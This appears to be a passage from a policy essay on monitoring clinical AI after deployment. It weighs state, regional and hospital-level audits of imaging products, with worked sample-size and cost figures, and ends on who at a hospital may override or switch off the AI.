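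The Chamber also wants the FDA to consider any human reviewer between the output and the clinical decision. That is reasonable if the reviewer catches the errors. In the British mammography experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers caught far fewer of the AI's misses when they used it. A rule that lowers a product's risk rating because a clinician checks its output should therefore require evidence of how well the check works.

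The argument for state monitoring is that only the state can require every site to send data, link AI results to a cancer registry and publish findings that embarrass a manufacturer. Moscow's city-run scheme shows that one public body can check dozens of products, and Babic and colleagues also want regulators to take a more active role. The weakness of state monitoring is that it depends on money and political will. Harvey (2026) writes in *Sharp focus* that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight into real-world use during 2026, but that patients and developers will benefit only if someone enforces and funds the monitoring. An agency that has just lost a third of its AI scientists may struggle to take on more work.

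Small hospitals have the strongest argument against doing all their monitoring themselves. At a hospital that does 1,000 head CTs a year, 50 of which show a bleed, detecting a fall in the AI's sensitivity from 90% to 80% takes 69 bleeds, or almost 17 months, even if experts check every scan. A hospital with 20,000 scans a year and the same proportion of bleeds would need 25 days. The Royal College suggests that hospitals without the technology for larger audits can get equivalent assurance from simple manual reviews on a smaller scale. For sensitivity this is too optimistic, because a small hospital has too few bleeds, however carefully it reviews them.

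The cost per patient is just as uneven. NICE lists a price of £17 for a second opinion on a skin lesion. At that price, re-reading 400 images every quarter costs £27,200 a year, which is £5.44 per patient for a hospital that scans 5,000 people with the product and about 5 pence for a network that scans 500,000. A regional or national audit would therefore be far cheaper per patient and would produce an answer sooner.

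A small hospital can still do the parts of monitoring that need no statistics. It can record software versions, count the images that never reach the AI, watch the flag rate and pass confirmed diagnoses to whoever pools them. It also has to decide in advance who may switch the AI off, a question Schabacker put to buyers at the November announcement. In practice, this means deciding who may override a single result, suspend the system across a department and judge when it is safe to restart. A registry or manufacturer may find a fault first, but someone on duty at the hospital has to act on it.
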